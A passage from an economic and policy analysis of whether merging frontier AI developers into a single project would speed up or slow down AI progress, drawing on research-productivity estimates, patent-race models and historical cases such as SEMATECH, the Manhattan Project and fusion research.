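| Solvers for logic problems | 2.14 | 90% interval 0.39–11.3 |

We can learn very little from the last four rows. For each of those fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for progress over the whole period, which they combined with a starting assumption that put the median of λ at 1. The American estimate is not much better, because research effort and productivity grew almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. That makes the 67 years of data worth about three independent observations, and they couldn't rule out a λ of zero.

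Chess is the most useful case. It resembles a merged project in that Stockfish is a single open-source program, so its contributors can build on each other's work. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day, so their λ of 0.39 describes the return to more experiments, not more people. At that value, running four times as many experiments would make methods improve 1.7 times faster (1.4 to 2.1 within two standard errors). However, a chess program is much simpler than a frontier model, and Erdil and colleagues warn that contributors may have run more tests when progress looked promising, which would bias the estimate.

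People who model AI progress still have to choose a value for λ. The documentation of *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses 0.4 in one calculation for software research and 0.14 in another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that it is also unknown how quickly people get better at using large amounts of research effort at the same time. A growing field has years to learn how to divide up its work, but a merged project would have to absorb several companies' staff all at once, so a λ estimated from gradual growth may be too high for a merger.

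### Why Brundage expects a speed-up

Brundage would pool capabilities only after his coalition had dealt with security and safety. He asks whether progress would speed up at that stage, given how fast it already is, and gives three reasons to think it would.

One way the project could speed up is by moving compute from automated safety research to capability research and to training and running frontier models, if it had put a lot of compute into safety to begin with. If the companies had stayed apart, most of that compute would probably have gone to capabilities all along. The move is therefore a reason to expect the project to go faster than it did in its early years, but not faster than the companies would have gone without it.

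Brundage also points out that companies, and especially individual projects within them, each have much less than half of the relevant compute. He expects a single project to gain substantially from pooling it, though perhaps by less than the increase in compute. This gain comes from a larger training run, and is at most a year for a merger of today's leading developers.

Brundage's remaining reason is that the companies' secret insights overlap only in part, so combining them would bring gains. He infers this from his impression that when one company publishes a new capability, it fairly often surprises people at the others, though he has no count of these surprises. This is decent evidence that companies keep some things secret until publication, but it doesn't show how long their rivals take to catch up afterwards. Rivals also learn from publication that something is possible, which may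 be a large part of what they needed to know.

He also suggests trying to divide the algorithmic secrets among separate teams to limit what any one leaker could take to an outside project, though he is unsure whether that would be workable. This would give up some of the gain from merging, because researchers couldn't combine their own discoveries with those of teams whose work they can't see.

### Four companies, merged or apart

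An original example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between λ and spillovers. Suppose four equally good companies each improve their methods at speed 1 when they learn nothing from one another. If they merge, research effort quadruples and the speed becomes 4^λ. If they stay apart, each company also benefits from a share σ of what each of its three rivals finds, so its speed is 1 + 3σ.

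With λ at 0.5, the merged project has a speed of 2. The separate companies match that speed when σ is one third, and if σ is higher, merging slows them down. With λ at 0.7, the merged project has a speed of 2.6 and the break-even σ is about 0.55. On these assumptions, critics who expect a large speed-up are right only if λ is high or spillovers are small.

If σ is 1 and λ is 0.5, this calculation oddly gives the separate companies a speed of 4 and the merged project a speed of 2, although the same people have the same information in both cases. That could be true only if rivals hardly ever repeat each other's work while colleagues in one project often do. If rivals repeat each other's work as much as colleagues do, it makes more sense to treat a share of the rivals' research as the company's own effort, which gives a speed of (1 + 3σ)^λ. Merging then always helps unless σ is 1, but it helps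 less.

| λ | Speed after merging | Break-even σ if discoveries add up | Merged speed ÷ separate speed at σ = 0.5, if discoveries add up | The same, if rivals repeat each other's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.55 | 1.06 | 1.39 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Which formula is more accurate depends on why parallel work overlaps. If the next good ideas are obvious to any expert, rivals will duplicate each other's work as much as colleagues do, and probably more, since they can't see each other's failures. If work overlaps because colleagues share a plan and a way of thinking, several companies will explore more ideas than one company would. That would support Davidson and Hadshar's warning, in Forethought's 2024 paper, that a single project might be less inventive.

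As with pooled compute, the faster pace would be temporary. If effort is multiplied by m, methods end up m^(λ/β) times better than they would have been. The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than λ alone, because when growth is steady it equals the growth rate of methods divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the ratio at about 1 for AI, because methods and effort have both roughly tripled each year.

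If rivals repeat each other's work, merging four equal companies multiplies the effort behind each one's progress by 4 / (1 + 3σ), which is 4 without spillovers and 1.6 with σ at one half. At the current 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute, the merger's better methods would be worth about six months of progress without spillovers and two months with σ at one half, on top of the gain from a larger training run. These numbers could easily be too high because they come from dividing growth rates, which is a shortcut. When Erdil and colleagues tried it on chess, it gave 2.4, while a more careful estimate gave 0.83.

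### How fast discoveries spread

Spillovers between companies would matter less if they arrived late, but the length of the delay also limits how much sharing secrets could add. If every discovery reached the other companies within six months, each company would know everything the industry knew six months earlier, plus its own recent findings. Sharing secrets could then give companies new methods at most six months sooner. Any further gain would have to come from ending duplicated work.

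Nobody outside the companies can observe the delay directly. Brundage noted that the American competitors are close in capability and that staff move between them, which hints at a short delay. But the companies' similar capabilities have at least three possible explanations, with different consequences for a merger. The companies may be learning each other's methods, in which case pooling secrets would add little. They may be finding the same methods independently, in which case a merger would free researchers who are now duplicating work. Or they may have different methods that happen to be about equally good, in which case combining them would add the most. Brundage's surprises at publication are some evidence for this last explanation.

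The House Homeland Security Committee reported the clearest case of rapid spread, Chinese copying of American models. Such copying works on any model the public can use, and it gives the copier some of the model's abilities without necessarily revealing how to train the next one. The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly one American company learns another's training methods.

A method may also be worth less to a company with fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress in pretraining is 2.5-fold a year at the frontier's scale but 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version, better methods don't help a developer until it has enough compute to use them. Spillovers to small developers would then be nearly worthless, while a merger would bring together the methods and the compute needed to use them.

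The companies could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The last answer would be an estimate of 2^λ from people who decide every week which experiments to run. Their guesses would be better evidence than chess, though a company might not want to publish them.

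### Researchers or experiments

So far, research effort has been one quantity, but it consists of people and compute for experiments. If experiments are what hold research back, bringing several companies' researchers together would add little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one can replace the other. They combined research compute K and labour L as

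effort = [γK^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−γ)L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Here γ sets the weight of compute, and ε, the number to be estimated, is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. If ε is above 1, a company short of one input can largely make up for it with the other. If ε is near 0, the company needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, and more of one alone adds almost nothing.

They estimated ε from how companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the more compute per employee a company buys in response, the higher ε must be. Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and people good substitutes.

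Whitfill and Wu then assumed that experiments must grow with frontier models to stay informative. They replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is research compute divided by the compute of the training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that experiments and researchers have to be combined in fixed proportions.

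Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year. They admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Cunningham's group, which includes Whitfill and Wu, now calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

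AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* offered some support for the second view. They said that compute for large experiments and the time experiments take could be bottlenecks, and that some new algorithms work only at large scale.

A merger of equals partly avoids the problem because it multiplies people and compute by the same factor. In the formula above, quadrupling both quadruples the effort, whatever the value of ε. The value of ε matters when the ratio of people to compute changes. If many researchers quit in protest at the merger, the project could use its chips to make up for much of the loss, but only if chips can substitute for people.

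The proportions also change if the project uses its chips for a bigger training run. Suppose four companies merge and make both the training run and the research compute four times larger. Each near-frontier experiment then needs four times as much compute, so the project can run only as many of them as one company did before. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, the additional researchers would have no compute to test their ideas on, and methods would improve no faster than at a single company. The project could have the larger run, the faster research, or some of each, but not all of both. The longer estimates of what pooled compute would gain, such as eleven months, assume that it could have both.

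### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do some AI research. Whitfill and Wu count research labour as the human researchers plus the number of AI copies that a company's inference compute can run. As AI takes over more of the work, pooling compute increasingly means pooling research labour, and it matters less whether the best human researchers agree to join. Merging would also give everyone in the project the best internal model that any of the companies had built.

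Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if AI automated AI research, each improvement could speed up the next by enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues work out what that would take. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or compute if

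(λ/β) × u × 6.5 > 1

where u is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point of capability. The 6.5 is the number of points that a model gains when its effective compute rises 2.7-fold. With λ/β at about 1, u has to be above 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, since early 2025, each additional point in a model's score has made engineers about 9% more productive. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey for the documentation of another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely exaggerated, but also that the gain per point is rising. OpenAI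 reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues do not calculate how much AI researchers would amplify a merger, but the same figures allow an estimate. Let G be the left side of their condition. When a merger improves methods, the better methods produce better AI researchers, who improve the methods again, and the total gain is 1 / (1 − G) times the original one. At 9%, G is a little under 0.6 and the gain more than doubles, so the two months in the example with spillovers become about five. If the engineers' true gain was twofold, G is about 0.3 and the two months become three. Critics of pooling have the most reason to worry as G approaches 1, because the multiplier then grows without limit and a small head start could become a large one.

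Several things would hold this back. AI writes code faster than it does the rest of research, and METR (2026), in a note on Anthropic's researchers, models research output as

output = code^b × other work^(1−b)

where b is the share of time that researchers spend on coding. If b is one half, four times as much code only doubles the output. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasters moved their date for full automation of coding three to five years later than in their previous model, in large part because they now expected less of a speed-up before that point.

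AI systems may also be worse value than human researchers on large projects. METR (2026) proposes measuring AI systems by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. Its first example is a public contest to train a small language model quickly, where it estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A merged project would spend much more than one company on the same problem, so it might reach that horizon sooner.

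Copies of one model would also probably duplicate each other's work more than different people do, because they tend to have the same ideas. That would make λ lower for AI labour than for human labour and reduce the gain from running four times as many copies. AI researchers would still need experiments, and if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, even a project with unlimited AI researchers would have to wait for its chips to run them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves out this bottleneck in order to study when AI can replace human thinking.

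Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently. If training depends on two processes and AI improves only one, the other soon limits progress, so they expect spurts instead of steady acceleration. Capabilities might also improve quickly in coding and mathematics while lagging in fields where results are harder to check. The objection to merging therefore depends partly on which ability takes an AI system past the dangerous threshold. Hacking is closer to the work that AI improves fastest than, for example, running a laboratory is.

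### What merged data would add

Data differ from chips and researchers because several teams can use the same data at once. Developers already train on much of the same public text, so merging those collections would add little. Their private data are more valuable, especially the practice tasks and feedback they use in post-training. A merged project could stop paying several times for similar tasks and spend the money on new ones.

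How much this would speed up progress depends on whether most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a disagreement about that. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that it is, while Ho and colleagues find that better methods mostly let developers get more from the data they have, which would make a data shortage less of a problem. If Millidge is right, some of the gain from pooling secrets would come from pooling data. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of pretraining text to be a one-time improvement, while developers can keep making more practice tasks, increasingly with AI's help. They found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data, so there is no good way to convert its value into months of progress.

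## How losing competitors changes spending and speed

A merged project might spend less than the separate companies and use the money less well, which the estimates so far don't account for. Companies that fear each other spend heavily, and when one backs the wrong method, another has usually backed a different one. A single project would lose both advantages. If the loss were large enough, merging would delay the dangerous threshold instead of bringing it closer.

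### How well one organisation would be run

Forethought doesn't estimate how much bureaucracy and lost inventiveness would slow a single project. The case for a large effect is that progress depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiments to fund and when to abandon a failing training run. A badly run organisation might get less done than a well-run one with a tenth of the budget.

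Poor management can more easily cancel the gains from extra effort if research benefits little from being done in parallel. At a λ of 0.2, the average across earlier studies of research, ten times the effort makes methods improve only 1.6 times as fast. Management that wasted 37% of that speed would cancel the advantage. At a λ of 0.4, it would have to waste 60%.

Competition also selects for good management, because the best-run company determines when a capability first arrives. Suppose four companies have equal resources, and management quality typically makes a company about 30% faster or slower than the norm. The best of the four will then be about 1.36 times as fast as a typical one. If the merged project is run only as well as a typical company, its extra research effort has to make up that difference before the merger speeds anything up. With four times the effort of a single company,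 the project is 28% faster than the best company at a λ of 0.4, and 3% slower at a λ of 0.2.

A government could avoid some of this loss by putting the best-run company in charge. But the company that is best at managing one laboratory may not be good at managing four, and no competitor would be trying to replace it if it got worse. A single project would also have no competitors to keep advancing the frontier if its technical approach failed. When Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth disappointed, the frontier kept advancing because other companies had taken different approaches. A single project could reduce this risk by having several teams try different approaches. Forethought notes that such teams might also race each other, so the project could keep some of the drive and some of the hazards of competition.

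### Why rivals spend more than one owner would

Economists have studied the spending question as a race for a patent. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each of several identical companies pays a sum at the start, which buys it a discovery rate h, its chance of success per unit of time. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. Because any success ends the race, the rates add up:

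expected wait = 1 / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

Suppose four research lines each have a discovery rate per decade equal to the square root of their spending. If each spends 1 unit, the total rate is 4 and the expected wait is 2.5 years. If each spends half a unit, the total rate falls to 2.83 and the wait rises to 3.5 years, which is 41% longer. If two lines close and the other two spend 2 units each, the total rate is also 2.83, so in this example losing half the independent approaches delays discovery as much as losing half the money.

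Loury found that when another company joins the race, each company spends less because its chance of winning falls, but the first discovery comes earlier. He also found that the companies spend more than would be best for them as a group, because a company deciding whether to speed up counts its own better chance of winning but ignores the loss to the others. An owner of all four lines would count that loss and so spend less on each.

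Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, treated research as a running cost that stops as soon as anyone wins. In their model, an extra rival reduces a company's chance of winning but also shortens the time it has to pay for research, and each company spends more, not less. AI developers have both kinds of cost. They commit to data centres and chips years ahead, but could stop paying for much of their staff and electricity quite quickly.

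Neither paper's general result gives the size of the cut that a single owner would make, but Lee and Wilde's formula for a company's expected profit allows an example. Leaving out fixed costs, it is

(V × h − x) / (a + h + r)

Here V is the value of the prize, x the company's spending, a the combined discovery rate of its rivals, and r the interest rate. With the square-root lines above, an interest rate of 10% a year, and a prize worth 2.25 times one line's spending over a decade, four competing companies each spend 1 unit. A single owner of the same four lines spends 0.29 on each, and the expected wait rises from 2.5 years to 4.6. The owner will get the prize eventually, so going slowly only delays it, and slower research costs less.

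The effect of losing competitors can depend on whether the winner keeps the prize. Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982) models companies that build up knowledge over time and can change their spending as the race goes on. With perfect patent protection, each extra rival makes every company invest more, as Lee and Wilde also found. When imitators also profit, the result can reverse. In her extreme example, imitation is free and immediate, and each of n companies ends up with 4 / (n + 1)² of what a patent would have been worth. That is 44% for each of two companies, but 16% for each of four. Every company then invests less as rivals are added, and her formulas imply that four companies together make slower progress than two, so merging four into two would speed up progress.

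AI lies somewhere between these cases. Discoveries spread between developers, but this takes time and money, and a company that is first by a few months can win many customers. The stronger the spillovers are, the less the fear of losing explains today's spending, and the less a merger would reduce that spending.

### What a leader has to lose

A company that earns money from a product gains less from replacing it than a newcomer would. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, traces this point to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its current model, and a better model would earn $25 billion a year and make the old one worthless. The monopolist would gain $15 billion a year by developing it, whereas a newcomer would gain $25 billion. Gilbert concludes that competition is more likely than monopoly to give the stronger incentive to innovate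 when companies already compete hard over the old product and the new one makes it obsolete. Both conditions seem to fit AI models well.

A monopolist that faces possible newcomers has an opposite incentive. If it loses the race, it has to share its market, so it may outspend a newcomer to prevent that. Gilbert and David Newbery developed the model that first showed this. The model assumes that whoever spends most is sure to win, and its conclusion fails if success is uncertain and the new product makes the old one obsolete. An exclusive joint project would have less reason to spend this way, because the law would keep newcomers out.

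In the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, a company's past research doesn't improve its chances today. That fits AI badly, since developers build each model on what they learned from the last. Gilbert describes models in which knowledge accumulates, but their predictions about the leader differ. If success is certain once a company has done enough research, a company that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader carries on as if it had no rivals. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, a leader may instead cut its spending and rely on what it already knows, while its rivals work harder. A merged project with several times the compute of anyone else might therefore slow down because it is ahead. It would lose some of its lead unintentionally, and wouldn't necessarily use the time for safety work.

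Gilbert's review of the measurements is also inconclusive. He finds some evidence that competition favours new products, and modest support for the view that large businesses gain more from better production methods because they apply them to more output. Frontier AI research produces both new products and cheaper ways to make them. American antitrust agencies have at least acted as if mergers can harm innovation, citing effects on innovation in 41 of the 109 mergers they challenged between 2000 and 2003.

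### When cooperation increases research

Patent races leave out something that a merger would change, which is who benefits when a discovery spreads. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, studied two companies that first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. Research lowers a company's production costs, and a share σ of each reduction also reaches its competitor. A company's output, and with it its profit before research costs, rises with

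(2 − σ) × own research + (2σ − 1) × the other company's research

The second term explains the result. A company's research makes it a tougher competitor, but some of the research also reaches its rival and helps it. The two effects balance when σ is one half. Above that, each company's research helps the other on balance, so companies acting alone do too little of it, and they do more when they decide together. Below one half, each company's research hurts the other on balance, so they do less when they decide together.

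D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also modeled a full merger, in which the companies stop competing for customers. The table gives amounts relative to two companies that compete in everything, calculated from the paper's formulas for one choice of how steeply research costs rise (bγ = 2 in the paper's notation).

| Spillover σ | Research, if they cooperate only on research | Research, if they merge fully | Sales, if they merge fully |
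|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 1.78 | 2.16 | 0.96 |

A fully merged company always does more research than companies that cooperate only on research, because it keeps more of what its discoveries earn. It also does more research than competing companies when σ is above 0.41. A misprint in the original paper reversed this inequality, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected it in an erratum.

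The table keeps σ the same before and after the merger, but integrated laboratories would presumably share everything, which the erratum models as a σ of 1 among the partners. If two companies with a σ of 0.2 merged and then shared fully, their research would be 1.9 times what it was. The formulas imply that a full merger with complete sharing does more research than two competitors, whatever σ was beforehand. This is the best theoretical support for critics who expect a merger to go faster, and it doesn't depend on pooled compute.

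The model rests on strong assumptions, however. It has no race, since the companies choose their research once and nobody wins by being early. It also has no duplicated work, so complete sharing doubles the value of everything either laboratory finds. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their analysis "very partial". Patent-race models include the race but mostly ignore what companies learn from each other along the way. Whether a merged company would do more research depends on whether racing or learning from each other matters more in AI, and there is too little evidence on how quickly secrets spread to tell.

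### What happened when companies combined their research

SEMATECH is the best-known case of competitors doing research together. Fourteen leading American chip makers, worried about losing market share, set it up in 1987, and the US government contributed about $100 million a year. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared members with other American chip companies to test two hypotheses about its effect. The "commitment" hypothesis was that the consortium made members spend more on research whose benefits spread to others. The "sharing" hypothesis was that it let members stop duplicating each other's research.

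Irwin and Klenow's data covered research spending as a share of sales from 1971 to 1993. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment published by the National Academies, describes the result as a small, marginally significant fall in members' spending, which Irwin and Klenow took as evidence that members were sharing research. Lower spending doesn't necessarily mean slower progress, because members could have learned as much for less if they had stopped repeating each other's experiments. The study didn't measure discoveries, so it can't show how much of the cut was duplicated work.

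SEMATECH's members also kept competing to sell chips, so each still had a reason to turn the shared research into better products. A full merger would remove that reason. The nearest evidence comes from drug companies that buy a competitor's unfinished drug. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma argue in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) that some buyers do this only to shut the project down before it can threaten a drug they already sell. Their data covered more than 35,000 American drug projects over 21 years, according to an early account from the Smith School of Business.

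Cunningham, Ederer and Ma found that acquired projects had a 23.4% lower development rate when they overlapped with the buyer's own. The effect was concentrated in markets where the buyer faced little current or future competition, consistent with Arrow's argument. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions, about 50 a year, were killer acquisitions, and that a disproportionate number fell just below the size that would have triggered antitrust review. They concluded that buyers dropping weaker projects did not explain the result.

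The commercial motive to close overlapping projects would be weaker in AI. A drug company closes a project to protect a patent that will earn money for years, while an AI model loses most of its value when a better one arrives. A joint project funded by a government might not have any sales to protect, though it would still have reason to close overlapping lines of research to save compute. The drug evidence gives some idea of how many overlapping lines an owner drops for commercial reasons, but very little idea of how many a joint project would drop or whether it would drop the right ones.

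### Rivals abroad and customers at home

A merger of American companies would still leave a Chinese rival, and fear of that rival is a large part of the case for a national project. To include such a rival in the race example, suppose a foreign company runs a fifth line, as good as any of the four at home.

| Who runs the four domestic lines | Spending on each | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, no foreign rival | 1.00 | 2.5 years |
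| One owner, no foreign rival | 0.29 | 4.6 years |
| Four companies, one foreign rival | 1.05 | 2.0 years |
| One owner, one foreign rival | 0.45 | 2.7 years |
| One owner who dreads a foreign win | 1.05 | 2.0 years |

A foreign rival makes the single owner spend more, but still less than half of what separate companies would. The last row adds a loss that a company wouldn't count. If the owner is a government that regards a foreign win as a loss 1.6 times the size of the prize, it spends as much as the four companies did. A government that feared a foreign win more would outspend them, and would reach the threshold sooner even if it gained nothing from pooling. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same merger could slow progress under a commercial owner and speed it up under a government. The example holds the foreign rival's abilities fixed, so it doesn't cover how China would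 respond.

Companies competing for customers can raise money on the promise of future sales, but a national project would also need continued funding from a legislature, which may lose interest once the project seems safely ahead. Even then, a funding cut would take a while to cancel the gain from pooling, because the merged project would start with all the chips the companies had already acquired.

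A merger of the five leading developers would have started with about 3.5 times the compute of the largest. Suppose each developer's stock would triple every year without a merger, as the world's stock roughly did in 2025, and the merged project bought half as many new chips as the five would have. After a year it would have 2.3 times the compute that the largest company would have had alone, and over several years the multiple would fall towards 1.75. The gain in the size of the largest run would shrink from almost eleven months of growth to about five. For the gain to disappear in the long run, the project would have to cut its purchases by 71%, the same cut that the single owner makes in the second row of the table. With a smaller cut, poor management could still remove the rest of the gain.

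Losing customers may matter as much as losing competitors. Forethought points out that companies have to sell their best systems to keep up with each other, an incentive a single project wouldn't have. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, when two companies with large research spillovers merge, they do more than twice as much research and sell slightly less. An AI project could shift much further from sales to research by moving the chips that serve customers to research, as long as someone other than customers paid for them.

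Public releases would then be a poor guide to the project's speed. If it released a new model every two years, that might look like the slowdown safety advocates had asked for, even while its internal systems improved faster than any company's had. Progress could also slow, because a project without paying customers would get less feedback on where its models fail and would face no embarrassment if they stopped improving.

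## How fast past merged research efforts went

Economic models leave open whether a merged project would be faster, and some people in the debate have turned to history. In a comment on the 2024 essay by Davidson and Hadshar, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that they had missed the most important consideration, that centralising would probably "massively slow down capabilities progress". Someone replied by asking whether the American nuclear programme had been slow because the government centralised it. Wentworth said no, if that meant the Manhattan Project, because almost nobody in the West had been working towards a bomb before it, so he thought it showed the effect of trying at all rather than of merging. He gave fusion power as an example of a slowdown, writing that many projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, and then the field centralised and "progress slowed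 to a crawl".

One of the essay's authors answered that they had counted a slowdown only as a reason the American lead over China might not grow, whereas Wentworth presumably counted it in favour of centralising because it would give extra time for safety work. Another commenter guessed that centralising would speed AI up. The examples can't help settle whether it would speed AI up or slow it down without some idea of what merged in each case and what would have happened otherwise.

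### The atomic bomb

Wentworth exaggerates how little bomb research existed before the Manhattan Project. When the US Army took over the bomb programme in the summer of 1942, physicists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley already had government contracts for uranium research, and Britain had its own bomb programme, Tube Alloys. Wentworth is right about the money, though, as these efforts had tiny budgets beside the roughly $2 billion that the Manhattan Project went on to spend. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, three years after the Army took over.

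The only real merger came in August 1943, when Britain agreed to fold its work into the American project. Britain had perhaps already made its most important contribution in 1941, while the projects were still separate, when a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible and helped persuade the Americans to commit themselves. The merger did bring useful scientists to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union merged with nobody, but with the stolen design it tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after starting its own crash programme. That was about as long as the Americans took.

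In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas, two researchers in politics and law, use the atomic bomb to examine when a government could reach AGI by spending heavily. They argue that even if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942, physicists had broken the problem into parts that separate teams could work on at the same time, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives. A crash programme can greatly speed up a field only once it has reached this stage, which Levin and Maas call the "runway".

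The Manhattan Project developed competing ways to enrich uranium, built reactors to make plutonium, and worked on two bomb designs at the same time. In mid-1944 Los Alamos discovered that the simpler design would not work with plutonium, and it moved much of its staff to the other one. One organisation can keep the variety of approaches that competitors provide if it can afford to duplicate work.

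The joint projects that AI proposals take their names from had much less money. Levin and Maas give these yearly costs, in 2020 dollars.

| Project | Who paid | Cost per year | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Mainly the United States | About $80 billion at its peak, scaled to the 2020 economy | 3.5 years |
| International Space Station | Several countries | $11–15 billion | 10 years |
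| ITER, a fusion reactor | Several countries | Just under $2 billion | 12 years of construction, as projected |
| Large Hadron Collider at CERN | Several countries | About $475 million | About 10 years |
| Human Genome Project | Several countries | About $400 million | 13 years |

In this list, countries shared the cost when little was at stake strategically, and a single country paid when it thought it was in a race. It is therefore hard to tell whether the international projects were slower because they were international or because nobody was in a hurry. The list includes no international project with a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's, and Forethought's Intelsat for AGI might be one.

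### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to be too hot for any solid container, so a tokamak uses magnets to hold it in a ring-shaped chamber. *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (Heninger, 2025), by Jeffrey Heninger, who worked in fusion before moving to AI policy, traces the field's international cooperation to 1969, when Soviet scientists with surprisingly good results from a Moscow tokamak invited a British team to measure its temperature for themselves. Most large programmes then turned to tokamaks. In the 1980s, governments began planning ITER, a giant tokamak now under construction in France, whose members are home to more than half of the world's population.

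Fusion is therefore more an example of governments concentrating on one design than of laboratories merging. Countries kept their own laboratories and tokamaks, and only the largest machine became a joint project.

It is also unclear whether progress slowed when governments chose the tokamak. Not Boring's *The Fusion Race*, a newsletter piece for investors, credits governments with half a century of improvement comparable to Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. It measures improvement by the triple product, which is the fuel's density times its temperature times how long it holds its heat. Progress slowed later. Quillette's *Fusion Power Is Coming* (2022) reports that JET, a tokamak built in Britain in the 1980s, had just produced 11 megawatts for five seconds. That was five times as long as its 1997 reaction lasted, but at no more power. JET was 35 years old and still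 the best machine in the world. Progress seems to have been quick while governments were building bigger tokamaks and to have stalled when the next one was too expensive for any of them to build alone.

One commenter in the thread argues that supporters of the tokamak won the competition for funding by promising that larger machines would perform better. They had formulas that predicted the improvement and an estimate of the cost, so governments funded one large machine instead of many small ones. On this view, there may be much better designs that nobody discovered because research on alternatives stopped. Another commenter replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, electronics and manufacturing, and that this difficulty probably led to centralisation.

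Heninger's account partly supports the reply. High-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at temperatures that are easier to maintain, had existed for decades, but mostly as specks of brittle material. He dates the breakthrough to 2018, when materials scientists at MIT put them on a metal backing to make a tape strong enough for construction. Magnets made from the tape can be twice as strong as ITER's, which cuts the volume a reactor needs by a factor of eight. That made a first reactor affordable for private investors, and the MIT group started a company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

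One critic of centralisation estimated from Wikipedia that about half of the new fusion companies don't use tokamaks, and pointed out that many use designs from the 1960s. If the lack of one new material had held everyone back, it would be odd for so many companies to start at the same time with different designs. Knowable Magazine's *Pursuing fusion power* counts more than 40 companies, most of them founded within the previous five years.

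The magnetic mirror is an old design that fits both explanations. It holds the fuel in a straight cylinder and uses stronger magnets at the ends to turn it back. The American government finished a large mirror machine at its Livermore laboratory in 1986 and closed it almost immediately, without running an experiment, to save money. ASME's *Fission Within Fusion* describes how Realta Fusion, a private company, is now working on mirrors. Heninger says that Realta and the University of Wisconsin were the first to use the new tape in a fusion experiment. So governments did drop a design that investors later funded, but the new version uses a material that did not exist in 1986.

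Money is probably the largest part of the explanation. American spending on magnetic fusion fell by more than half, after inflation, between the early 1980s and the late 1990s. Heninger names scarce government funding as a constraint on the whole field, and he wonders whether cooperation made it worse by removing a rivalry that might have attracted more funding. He points to the moon race, where beating the Russians persuaded budget officials in a way that simply going to the moon would not have.

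ITER also competed with other research for limited funding. The American government closed MIT's tokamak in 2016, while the US contribution to ITER was taking up a large part of the fusion budget. Some of the tokamak's researchers then worked on the smaller reactor that the new tape made possible. The joint project didn't stop them, because they could leave and find investors.

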